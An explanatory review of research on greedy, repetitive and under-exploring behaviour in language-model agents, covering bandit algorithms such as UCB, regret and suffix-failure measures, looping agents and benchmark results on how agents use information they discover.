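# Greedy and repetitive behaviour in language-model agents, and how designed rewards counteract it

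## Greedy choice, exploration and where a reward can enter

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment and reads the results. The environment may be a computer terminal, a simulated household, a board game or a row of buttons that give different rewards. Such agents often settle early on the best action they have tried, or repeat one action, and stop responding to what they observe. Researchers have studied this fault for decades in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A program that always takes the action with the best record so far may never learn that another action is better. Researchers try to correct this behaviour in language models mostly by changing the reward. They put scores in the model's prompt, train the model on scores, or add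 a bonus for trying something new.

### The agent loop

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines the agent's loop formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which joins the history $H_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$ of observations and actions so far. The agent then chooses an action $a_t$ using a policy $\pi(\cdot \mid H_t, g)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the history and the goal $g$. The policy is the language model, and the history is text in its prompt. At the end of the task, a reward function returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

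Most current agents also write out some reasoning before they act. In the experiments in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains instructions followed by the most recent actions and rewards. The model, one of Google's Gemma2 family, writes a short chain of thought and ends with a line such as "ACTION=red". A program searches the text for that pattern and carries out the action. If it finds no valid action, it carries out a random one, so badly formatted answers can account for a little of the variety in the agent's actions.

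*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents the environment in this loop as two functions. The transition function determines what state follows an action, and the reward function scores the action. The agent always receives the result of the transition function as its next observation, but whether the model receives the reward depends on how the experimenter built the system.

### Two rules for choosing a button

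The bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest environment in which greedy choice does harm. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed but unknown average payoff, and learns the payoff only of the option it picked. Statisticians have worked on the problem since 1933, as Slivkins (2019) notes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. It is useful for testing how language models choose because they don't also have to remember a map or carry out a long plan.

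Regret measures how badly an agent does. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after $n$ rounds as

$$n\mu^* - \sum_j \mu_j\, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option, $\mu_j$ that of option $j$, and $\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$ the expected number of times the agent picks $j$. An agent that spends 100 rounds on an option worth 0.4 when another is worth 0.6 has a regret of 20.

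The greedy rule picks the option with the best average result among those already tried. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each average that shrinks as the option collects trials. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, give the index of option $a$ as

$$\text{average reward of } a + \sqrt{C / n_a},$$

where $n_a$ counts the trials of $a$, and they set $C = 1$. An option can therefore reach the top because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it. An untried option has an infinite index and goes first.

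A prompt from Schmied and colleagues shows how the two rules can lead to different choices. The agent is in a room with five buttons and has made five presses. Green gave rewards of 0.3 and later 0.24, blue gave 0.1, orange gave −0.5 and red gave 0.5. The agent has not pressed yellow.

| Button | Presses | Average | UCB index ($C = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
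| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 0 | none | infinite |

The greedy rule presses red, while UCB presses yellow. The table also ranks blue above green, although green has paid more, because blue has been pressed only once and green twice, which leaves more uncertainty about blue. If yellow then pays 0 and red keeps paying exactly 0.5, red's index falls to 1.21 after its second press and 1.08 after its third. Blue's index is then higher than red's, so UCB presses blue again.

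Pressing yellow has the same expected payoff as pressing red, and it yields more information. Schmied and colleagues draw each button's true average at random, evenly between 0 and 1, so the best guess at yellow's average before anyone presses it is 0.5. The best guess for red, after a single payoff of 0.5, is also 0.5. The prompt omits how the averages were drawn, so the model cannot make this calculation exactly, but the example shows how weak the case for red is after one press.

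### How greedy choice fails for good

A greedy agent tries two options once each. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and otherwise they give 0. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better option gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The worse option's average then starts at 1 and will drift down towards 0.4, but after one success it can never reach 0. The better option's average stays at 0 unless the agent picks it again, so the agent never does, and it loses an average of 0.2 per round for as long as the test runs.

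The true risk is higher than 0.16. Both options return 0 with probability 0.24, and a greedy rule that breaks ties at random then picks between them until one gives a reward. The agent stays with that option permanently. In each such round, the better option gives a reward with probability 0.3 and the worse one with probability 0.2, so the worse one is first 40% of the time. That adds 0.096, which brings the chance of permanent failure to at least 0.256.

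Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a larger version with one option at 0.6 and four at 0.4. In 48% of 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, the greedy rule never picked the best option in the second half of the run. UCB failed this way in 2% of runs. They note that with $n$ initial trials of each option, the chance of this failure shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a longer warm-up helps only slowly. Having related options, where a result on one carries information about the rest, does not help much either. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that misleading first samples can make a decoy option look best, after which the decoy yields exactly the reward that the mistaken estimates predict, so no later observation corrects the error.

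These calculations overstate how well a language-model agent explores, because the textbook greedy rule begins by trying every option once. A language model doesn't have to do this, and in the five-button room it might never press yellow.

Greed is not always a mistake, because how much reward it loses depends on how long the agent has to play. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) splits the regret of greedy rules into a one-off loss from sampling options that the rule later abandons and a loss that grows every round in runs that lock onto a worse option. Exploring for longer reduces the second loss but increases the first. The paper studies a softened greedy rule that scores each option as $(S + \alpha)/(N + \beta)$, where $S$ counts successes and $N$ trials. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the better option in the unlucky case above scores 0.5 after its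 first failure instead of 0. The worse option's score sinks towards 0.4, and once it drops below 0.5 the rule returns to the better one. Under the paper's bound, stronger softening makes permanent lock-in exponentially rarer, but for a short enough run it is best not to soften the rule.

Auer and colleagues' version of UCB gives each option a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln n / n_j}$, which grows slowly while the option sits unused, so every option eventually gets another trial. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the two-option example, their theorem caps UCB's regret at about $40 \ln n$, while the greedy rule's regret grows by roughly 0.05 per round on average. The cap falls below the greedy rule's regret only after about 7,000 rounds. UCB usually does far better than its cap, but bandit tests of language models last 50 to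 500 rounds, so the theorem alone cannot show that a greedy agent chose badly in them. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds that with a large number of options, the greedy rule explores somewhat without a bonus, because disappointing results keep moving it on to the next option.

### Four cases of a missing reward

A score can reach an agent in two ways. The experimenter can put it in the prompt, where the model reads it as text and its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, stay unchanged. Or a training program can use it to update the weights. "Without an explicit reward" can mean that the prompt contains no score, that training uses none, or that a reward exists but gives no credit for exploring, and the remedy is different in each case.

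| Case | What is missing | Procedure that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| No score in the prompt | The model reads observations but no numbers | Printing scores beside past attempts |
| Score in the prompt, no training on it | Weights that have learned to use the scores | Hints and summaries in the prompt; reinforcement learning on the scores |
| Training by imitation only | Any link between what an action earned and how likely it becomes | Demonstrations by an agent that explores; reinforcement learning on the task reward |
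| Training on task reward only | Any direct payment for finding something out | An exploration bonus or a penalty for uninformative actions |

An agent can fall under more than one heading, since the first two concern the prompt and the last two the training.

An agent repairing software is typically in the first case, because it reads error messages and file listings but receives no numerical score for its performance. The scored-prompt procedure of *Reward Is Enough* (2025) moves the agent into the second case by providing a score in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

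The bandit prompts of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and those of Schmied and colleagues before training, belong to the second case. They list every past payoff, and models still act greedily. A printed score may not even act as a reward. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped, randomised or removed the scores on four benchmarks with six models, and the rate of improvement hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with greedy behaviour in bandits, where a model must use the payoffs to identify the button it favours. The effect of a printed score probably depends on whether the task can be done without it, and in the five-button task the scores are the only information about which button is best.

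Imitation training does not use the reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both maximise the sum of $\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the log-probability of each next piece of text $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the text before it. This makes a demonstrated action more likely whether or not it was rewarded. *Align While Search* (2025) reports that a model searching simulated households repeated much the same search across layouts, even after fine-tuning on expert trajectories. Imitation can teach exploration if the demonstrator explores. Schmied and colleagues trained models on records of UCB runs and brought their regret close to UCB's. But such a model learns the demonstrator's habits, so the demonstrator must already be good at the task.

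In the fourth case a reward does update the weights, but it scores only the task. Yang and colleagues describe the usual reward for language models as zero at every intermediate step and a single score at the end. *Look Before You Leap* observes that under such a reward each action serves the immediate task, and calls the resulting pattern exploitative. A task reward can still encourage exploration indirectly. If pressing yellow at step 6 reveals a better button, the total at step 50 is higher, and training can reinforce the press. But this can happen only in runs where the agent pressed yellow, and a model that has already settled on red produces few of them. An exploration bonus rewards the press itself. Schmied and colleagues added 1 to the reward whenever the model chose an action it had not yet tried in that episode. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*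 (2026) instead penalises actions that yield no new informative observation.

A designed reward can serve a purpose other than exploration. Even in their runs without the exploration bonus, Schmied and colleagues deducted 5 points whenever the model's answer contained no valid action. This penalty taught the model to keep to the required format.

### Variety, exploration and reactivity

An agent that picks its actions at random never gets stuck on one option, but it never settles on the best one either. The ε-greedy rule follows the greedy rule most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any option at random. Auer and colleagues point out that if ε stays constant, regret again grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the rule keeps sampling bad options long after their averages have shown that they are bad. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision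 Making* (2023) contrasts ε-greedy, which explores uniformly, with UCB, which explores adaptively by concentrating its trials where the outcome could still change the choice.

Language models can fail by choosing too uniformly as well as too greedily. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that, with some prompt designs, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked all five options about equally often throughout the run. It never abandoned the best option, but it earned little because it never came to favour that option over the others. These runs would rank among the best if agents were scored by how many different actions they take.

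Reactivity is the degree to which an agent's actions change, in ways that serve its goal, when its observations change. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate it from variety with an identity from information theory. Let $X$ be everything the model reads before a turn and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. Then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The left side is the total variety of the reasoning. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the part that depends on the input, and the last term is the variety that remains when the input stays the same. The last term can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero. The model's reasoning then varies between attempts but does not depend on the problem. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in agents during reinforcement learning and named it template collapse.

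The same identity, applied to actions, distinguishes the button-pressing agents. An agent that presses one of five buttons at random, whatever it has seen, has the greatest possible variety, about 2.3 bits per press, and a mutual information of zero. An agent that works through the buttons in a fixed order tries all five within five presses but also ignores the payoffs. The greedy rule's choice, ties aside, follows entirely from the averages in its input, so it depends on that input as closely as any rule can, yet it never tries yellow. Mutual information measures dependence of any kind, useful or not, so a rule that always pressed the worst-paying button would score as well as the greedy one.

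An agent can also find something valuable and not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. One was AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars. In 97.54% of attempts there, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b displayed the documentation of a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.53% of attempts. More exploration would not have helped, since the agent already had the information in its prompt. The low rate of use may overstate the fault, because the count does not distinguish overlooking the command from avoiding it because of training not to use answer keys.

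## Detecting greedy and repetitive behaviour

A tester can detect most of this behaviour in a log of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The tester needs more than one measure, because an agent that acts at random does well on some measures and an agent that never explores does well on others. The table lists six measures in the order a tester would apply them.

| Measure | Definition | What the tester needs |
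|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Share of the available actions that the agent has tried at least once | The log and a list of the actions |
| Share of greedy choices | Share of rounds in which the agent picks the option with the best average so far | The payoffs |
| Suffix failure | The agent never picks the best option from a given round to the end | Knowledge of which option is best |
| Action entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability over the actions | The model's probabilities |
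| Repeat rate | Share of steps that repeat an earlier action although nothing has changed | A rule for what counts as the same action |
| Use of new information | Share of runs in which the agent acts on a useful fact that it has seen | A fact whose discovery and use leave traces in the log |

### Action coverage

Schmied and colleagues define action coverage at step $t$ as

$$C_t = \frac{|\{a \in A : N_t(a) > 0\}|}{|A|},$$

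where $A$ is the set of available actions and $N_t(a)$ the number of times the agent has chosen $a$ so far. They measured it for Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 64 bandits of 50 steps each. With 10 buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models reached 45%.

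For comparison, an agent that pressed buttons at random 50 times would on average try more than 99% of 10 buttons and 92% of 20. With 10 buttons, it would match the larger models' 65% after about 10 presses. The Gemma2 models' coverage stopped growing after about 10 steps, and it stayed flat when Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 steps.

The exact figures depend on how the prompt names the options. When the options were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of 10 options and 60% of 20. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two other model families from 2024, also stopped exploring early. With 20 options, the best Llama 3 model tried 65% and the best Qwen2.5 model tried 35%. Without a chain of thought, the smallest Qwen2.5 model always tried five of ten options and then settled on one, which looks more like a fixed routine than a response to the payoffs.

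When the 2B model used a chain of thought, 3.19% of its steps were random presses that replaced badly formatted answers. That is about 1.6 random presses per run, in runs where the model tried only four buttons in all. These presses probably inflate coverage only a little, because many came at the first step, where any press adds a button.

An agent with low coverage may still have played well. In a 50-step test with 20 buttons, trying each button once takes 40% of the run. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB in this test, and Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run.

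Longer tasks offer too many possible actions to count, so *Look Before You Leap* counts checkpoints. It puts agents into three text environments, including simulated households, without a task and measures the share of checkpoints they reach. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 28.5% on average, which fell to 18.8% after reinforcement learning on a task reward. The paper also tests whether the exploration was useful by comparing how often a fixed model completes tasks with and without a preceding exploration phase. Poor exploration could lower the success rate, so testers should not assume that reaching more checkpoints is a benefit in itself.

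### Greedy choices and suffix failure

The share of greedy choices measures how closely an agent follows the greedy rule. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) calls it the exploitation rate and uses it, along with regret, to compare language models with people. Suffix failure is a more direct sign of greedy collapse. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give each run $R$ of $T$ rounds a value $\mathrm{SuffFail}(t,R)$, which is 1 if the agent never picks the best option in rounds $t$ to $T$ and 0 otherwise. They average this value over all runs to get the suffix failure frequency, which they usually report for the second half of the run ($t = T/2$).

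Their 2024 study is now history as far as the models are concerned. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023. The prompts varied in five ways:

- The options were buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting.
- The history was a raw list of rounds or a summary with the number of trials and the average reward of each option.
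- The model answered with one option or with a probability for each option.
- The model answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first.

These choices give 32 prompt designs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration comes from the model's own choice of action. The main test used the same five-option bandit and 100 rounds as their simulation of the greedy rule. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they tested it on ten representative configurations with ten runs each.

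The table compares some of GPT-4's results with those of three standard algorithms. Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the payoffs so far. The reward column gives the median over runs, scaled so that 0 is the expected reward for always picking a worse option and 1 is the expected reward for always picking the best. Evenness is the share of rounds spent on the least-chosen option, multiplied by the number of options, so 1 means all options were chosen equally often.

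| Agent | Reward | Suffix failures | Greedy choices | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answers as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 0.47 | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

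With the basic prompt, GPT-4 made fewer greedy choices than UCB, yet it abandoned the best option in half of its runs. It tended to stay with one option for many rounds, whether or not that option had the best average. A tester who looked only at greedy choices would have missed this failure. A high rate of greedy choices can also suggest a failure where there is none. On an easier bandit, with four options and a gap of 0.5 between the best and the rest, most GPT-4 configurations were highly greedy but still avoided suffix failures.

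The last row shows the only configuration that explored well. It combined GPT-4 with the hint, the external summary and a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason step by step. In a longer check of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs. The same prompt with a raw history had them in 12%, so the summary helped. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary is easy to write for five buttons but may be hard to design for a more complex environment.

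They also tried a shorter test, showing an agent a ready-made history of 30 rounds and asking for one choice. The answers depended heavily on where the history came from. For example, UCB picked the least-tried option in 46% of histories from random play, but in only 9% of histories from its own play. Some GPT-3.5 configurations that failed over whole runs looked normal in this test. A tester should therefore let the agent play complete runs and compare it with UCB on the same bandit.

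### Why average reward hid the failure

After 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had earned more than UCB. In some runs it settled on the best option almost immediately, and in others it hardly ever picked that option. An agent that locks onto the best option in half its runs and onto a worse one in the other half scores 0.5 on average. UCB scores only 0.55 at this stage because it is still exploring. Over a longer run UCB's score climbs towards 1, while the locked-in agent's average stays at 0.5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues confirmed this with a 500-round test, in which more than 60% of the basic prompt's runs had suffix failures and its reward was well below UCB's.

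Chance also makes the rewards harder to compare. Each round gives a reward of 0 or 1, so the average over 100 rounds varies by about 0.05 from run to run. That is 0.25 on the reward scale, where the 0.2 gap between the best option and the others counts as 1. On this scale, the median of ten runs is still uncertain by about 0.1, more than GPT-4's lead of 0.08 over UCB. Suffix failures are much easier to distinguish from luck. If GPT-4 had UCB's failure rate of 2%, the chance of five or more failures in ten runs would be less than one in a million.

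*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) still evaluates agents by reward, but measures exploration and exploitation separately. It calculates the reward that a perfect decision-maker could have earned with the information the agent had gathered. If even that reward falls short of the maximum, the agent explored too little. If the agent earned less than that reward, it used the information poorly.

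### Tests of newer models

*Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026) makes a similar split in a test of five models on a task where measurements contain random error. The agent decides what to measure and then makes a final pick. Exploration loss is the value it misses by never measuring the better options, and selection loss is the value it misses by choosing wrongly among those it did measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) had an exploration loss of 0.93 and a selection loss of 0.16. The losses were 0.70 and 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.04 and 0.02 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The totals lie between 1.06 and 1.09, so the final picks were almost equally good, although Gemini 3.1 Pro explored better than the other two and chose worse. All three lost more from insufficient exploration than from poor selection. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt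 did not mention measurement error, so they might do better with more reasoning or a fuller prompt.

Early lock-in also appears when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegates work to one of two peers, one better than the other, over 50 rounds. In 30 runs, UCB tried both peers and then mostly used the better one. The language models committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same two-group pattern in 2024.

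*Failing to Explore* (2026) compared language models to simple programs that explore for a while and then exploit. The programs outperformed the models on every task and at every step budget. In one task, the agent searches for the highest point of a landscape by querying positions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, often found a local peak early and used most of its remaining queries near it.

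These tests use options with little or no meaning, which removes an advantage that language models have in practice. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring and exploiting separately. When the models had to choose using data already in the prompt, all of them did worse than a simple linear regression, even with tools or summaries to help. But they were useful for exploring large sets of meaningful options, because they could suggest sensible candidates. However, *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that what a model already associates with the options biases its exploration. A tester can check for this bias by repeating the test with neutral or shuffled names.

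### Entropy and repeated actions

Coverage and suffix failure describe what an agent did. Action entropy describes how firmly the model had settled on an action at a given step. Schmied and colleagues calculate it as

$$H = -\sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid \tau) \log \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

where $\pi(a \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the model gives to action $a$ after the history $\tau$. They run the model once for every possible action to obtain these probabilities. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one action and reaches its maximum, $\log |A|$, when all actions are equally likely. They used it to study frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt.

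An agent can have low entropy and still explore well. UCB does, although it chooses deterministically except when breaking ties. Raising entropy through the temperature setting does little to prevent suffix failures. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had them in five of ten runs at temperature 0 and four of ten at temperature 1. Entropy is most useful when a tester tracks it over time. If it falls while coverage is still low, the agent is settling too early.

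Whether a high repeat rate signals a problem depends on the task. Pressing the best button 40 times in a row is correct in a bandit task, but rerunning a database query on unchanged data yields nothing new. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, a 2026 post on Armin Catovic's blog armincat, describes an agent that answered questions about the company Funnel's business data. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the agent executed a single successful SQL query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one case, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept repeating the query to get more rows. No error message appeared, so a monitor that counted failed calls would have missed the loop. Catovic also blames the system around the model, because it did not clearly mark previews as incomplete and had no safeguard against repeated calls. These two runs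 are extreme examples and don't show how common such loops are.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how often models get into loops in one kind of task, where they have to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 looped in 66% of the games that the researchers inspected, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. The problem was worst in the hardest games. In nearly all of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had returned to an earlier page but still failed to change its strategy.

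*Claw-Eval* (2026) classified 648 model-task pairs in which the model failed all three attempts at an office-style task. The most common fault, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. In another 8.2%, the agent met a tool error and never got past it. These shares are approximate because Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the failures and had to assign exactly one fault to each pair. Testers should run each task several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on another attempt. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% all three times.

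### Exploration errors on a map

Repetition is hard to judge in a longer task because a sensible agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, designed a test that separates useful backtracking from pointless movement. An agent moves up, down, left or right across a grid. At each cell it learns only which directions are open and whether the cell holds a subtask. Some subtasks require others first, and the agent succeeds when it completes the final one. The subtasks have random four-character names, so the model cannot guess their order from general knowledge. The agent's total number of moves is limited to three times the number of open cells on the map.

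The scoring uses only the agent's moves and the state of the map. At every step, a program works out which cells would be productive destinations:

| Situation | Productive destinations | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| No known subtask is ready | Unvisited cells that it knows it can reach | Explore |
| The final subtask is ready | The cell of the final subtask | Exploit |
| Other subtasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | The cells of those subtasks | Exploit |
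| Other subtasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Both | Either |

A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any of these destinations. This rule alone would miss an agent that walks back and forth between two destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. For such cases the program also computes a stale score from the moves since the agent last completed a subtask or entered a new cell,

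$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of separate closed loops in the path. The term $e_t$ counts uses of the same connection between cells beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. A move that raises the score is an error. If an agent starts in the middle of an explored corridor, steps up, returns, steps down and returns again, only the last move is an error, because it is the third visit to the middle cell. Going into a branch once and coming back does not raise the score.

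Each error counts against exploration, exploitation or both, depending on what the situation required. The program then divides the number of errors of each kind by the number of steps that required that kind of action. It never compares the agent with a single correct route, so agents with different strategies can all score well.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The logarithm of a model's exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates between models, while the exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. This shows that the models that failed did so mostly because they failed to search. Some of this follows from the design of the task, because an agent has to find the subtasks before it can complete them.

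Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, so frontier models can explore a small map well. In the second half of its runs, Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to the goal. Claude tended to go straight there through cells it had already visited, even when an equally short path crossed unvisited ones. Claude's preference did no harm here, but it might in a task where the unvisited cells held something useful.

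Weaker models improved with modest help. For GPT-4.1, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise unvisited cells gave the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate of the four prompts tested. Results also improved when a simple program provided a written summary of the map at every step, listing the visited cells, the reachable unvisited cells and the subtasks that were ready. With this summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The summary contained only what the agent had already seen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that summarising past payoffs helped.

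Meaningful names affected the two models differently. In a set of cooking tasks, replacing the random codes with names such as "Tomato Pasta" raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, but its exploration error rose by a third and its exploitation error fell to a sixth of its previous value. It apparently became more likely to pursue known subtasks and less likely to search for new ones.

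The error rates are an imperfect way to rank models because an agent's own path determines how many of its steps require exploration, so the rates for two models on the same map have different denominators. Park and colleagues therefore recommend reading them alongside the success rate. The samples are also small, with 27 runs per model and prompt in the main test and 20 in the cooking test.

### Use of new information

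Engländer and colleagues test whether an agent uses a planted solution that it finds. They count a discovery when a command displays the solution's name or documentation in the agent's prompt, and an interaction when the agent then opens, runs or calls the solution. The agent attempted each task ten times, and they report the share of attempts in which each event occurred and the share of tasks in which it occurred at least once.

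For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between discovering the solution and using it was narrower on the other two benchmarks than the 97.54% against 0.53% already reported for AppWorld. Both benchmarks placed the solution in a file in the agent's working directory. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model discovered the file in 81.2% of attempts and used it in 37.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it discovered the file in 98.2% and used it in 17.4%. GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning also discovered the solution more often than they used it on all three benchmarks.

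To check whether the agents were avoiding the solution on purpose, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning in attempts where the agent had seen the solution but not used it. For gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, 78.3% of these attempts never mentioned the command, and 21.0% mentioned it without making any plan to use it. The agent never expressed suspicion of a trap on any benchmark. This makes deliberate avoidance unlikely, though an agent could avoid the solution without writing down why. On SWE-Bench, giving the file a name that marked it as something to read first did not make agents more likely to open it.

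The agents could use the solution when told to. On Terminal-Bench, an instruction to find and run the file raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of use to 95% and its success rate from 55.9% to 81.7%. A request to reflect, inserted when the file first appeared, raised the rate of use from 37.1% to 53.3%.

A low rate of use matters less when the agent can do the task without the planted solution. GLM-4.7 solved 63.3% of AppWorld attempts with no solution planted, and when one was planted, it called the command in only 0.3% of attempts. But gpt-oss-120b failed more than half of its attempts with the solution available, so it had much to gain from using it.

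Agents that had a dedicated file-editing tool as well as a command line consistently used the solution less often than agents with only a command line. On SWE-Bench, adding the editing tool reduced gpt-oss-120b's rate of use from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent framework and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, while an agent without one has to look around first. One model was fine-tuned without the editor and still used the solution less when it had one, so they attribute the habit to pre-training. The editor also raised the success rate, even on the original benchmark. An agent can therefore become less responsive to surprises while getting better at its usual work, and this would not be visible from success rates alone.

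More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used the file rose from 11.1% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.1% at the highest. Among attempts that found the file, the share that used it also rose, from 17.7% to 45.7%, so finding the file more often doesn't fully explain the increase. On AppWorld, the rate of use stayed near zero at every setting. The best prompt, which told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, also produced the highest success rate per attempt on the original Terminal-Bench tasks.

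Engländer and colleagues also tested the effect of fine-tuning data by training copies of Command A Reasoning on successful attempts from different sets of tasks, with about 20,000 turns per set. One copy learned from AppWorld tasks and another from a broader range of command-line tasks. The table shows how the two performed on AppWorld with the solution planted.

| Training data | Success per attempt | Solution used, per attempt | Solution used at least once in ten attempts |
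|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld tasks | 44.2% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
| Broader command-line tasks | 34.5% | 6.3% | 41.5% |

Narrow training made the agent better at solving tasks in a single attempt and less likely to use an unexpected shortcut. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained agent solved slightly more tasks, 69% against about 66%, which suggests that it tried a wider range of approaches. The match between training and task also mattered. When Engländer and colleagues compared the copy trained on command-line tasks with one trained on software bugs, each used the planted solution more often on the kind of task it was trained on.

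They then tried to train the missing behaviour directly, again by imitation. They selected examples with exploratory first moves, removed and restored files halfway through tasks, and inserted misleading turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these methods made the agent use planted solutions more often.

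## Finding the cause of the behaviour

An agent that presses the red button 40 times in a row may do so for several reasons. It may copy the action that fills its history, or favour red because it has the best average reward so far. It may work out that yellow should come next and press red anyway. Or the run may be too short to make trying yellow worthwhile. The log looks the same in each case, so a tester has to change the set-up and see whether the behaviour changes.

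| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies whatever is frequent in its prompt | Repeat a poor action many times in the history | The model picks the poor action |
| Imitation training gives no value to information | Fine-tune by imitation on records of an agent that explores | The model stays greedy |
| The model fails to act on correct reasoning | Have it calculate the best action before it acts | The calculation is right and the action is wrong |
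| The run is short enough for greed to be sensible | Lengthen the run | The model tries more options |

Several of these explanations can hold for one model, and models of different sizes can fail for different reasons.

### Copying the most frequent action

Schmied and colleagues test for copying with artificial histories. They start with 2 to 10 random presses on a ten-button bandit and repeat the last press up to 100 more times. They then calculate the probability the model gives each button. For each model, they do this with five different repeated buttons and five histories per button.

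Each of the model's choices counts as frequent, greedy or other. If the most frequent button also has the best reward, choosing it counts as greedy. A choice in the frequent group therefore always has a better alternative in the same prompt, so greed cannot explain it.

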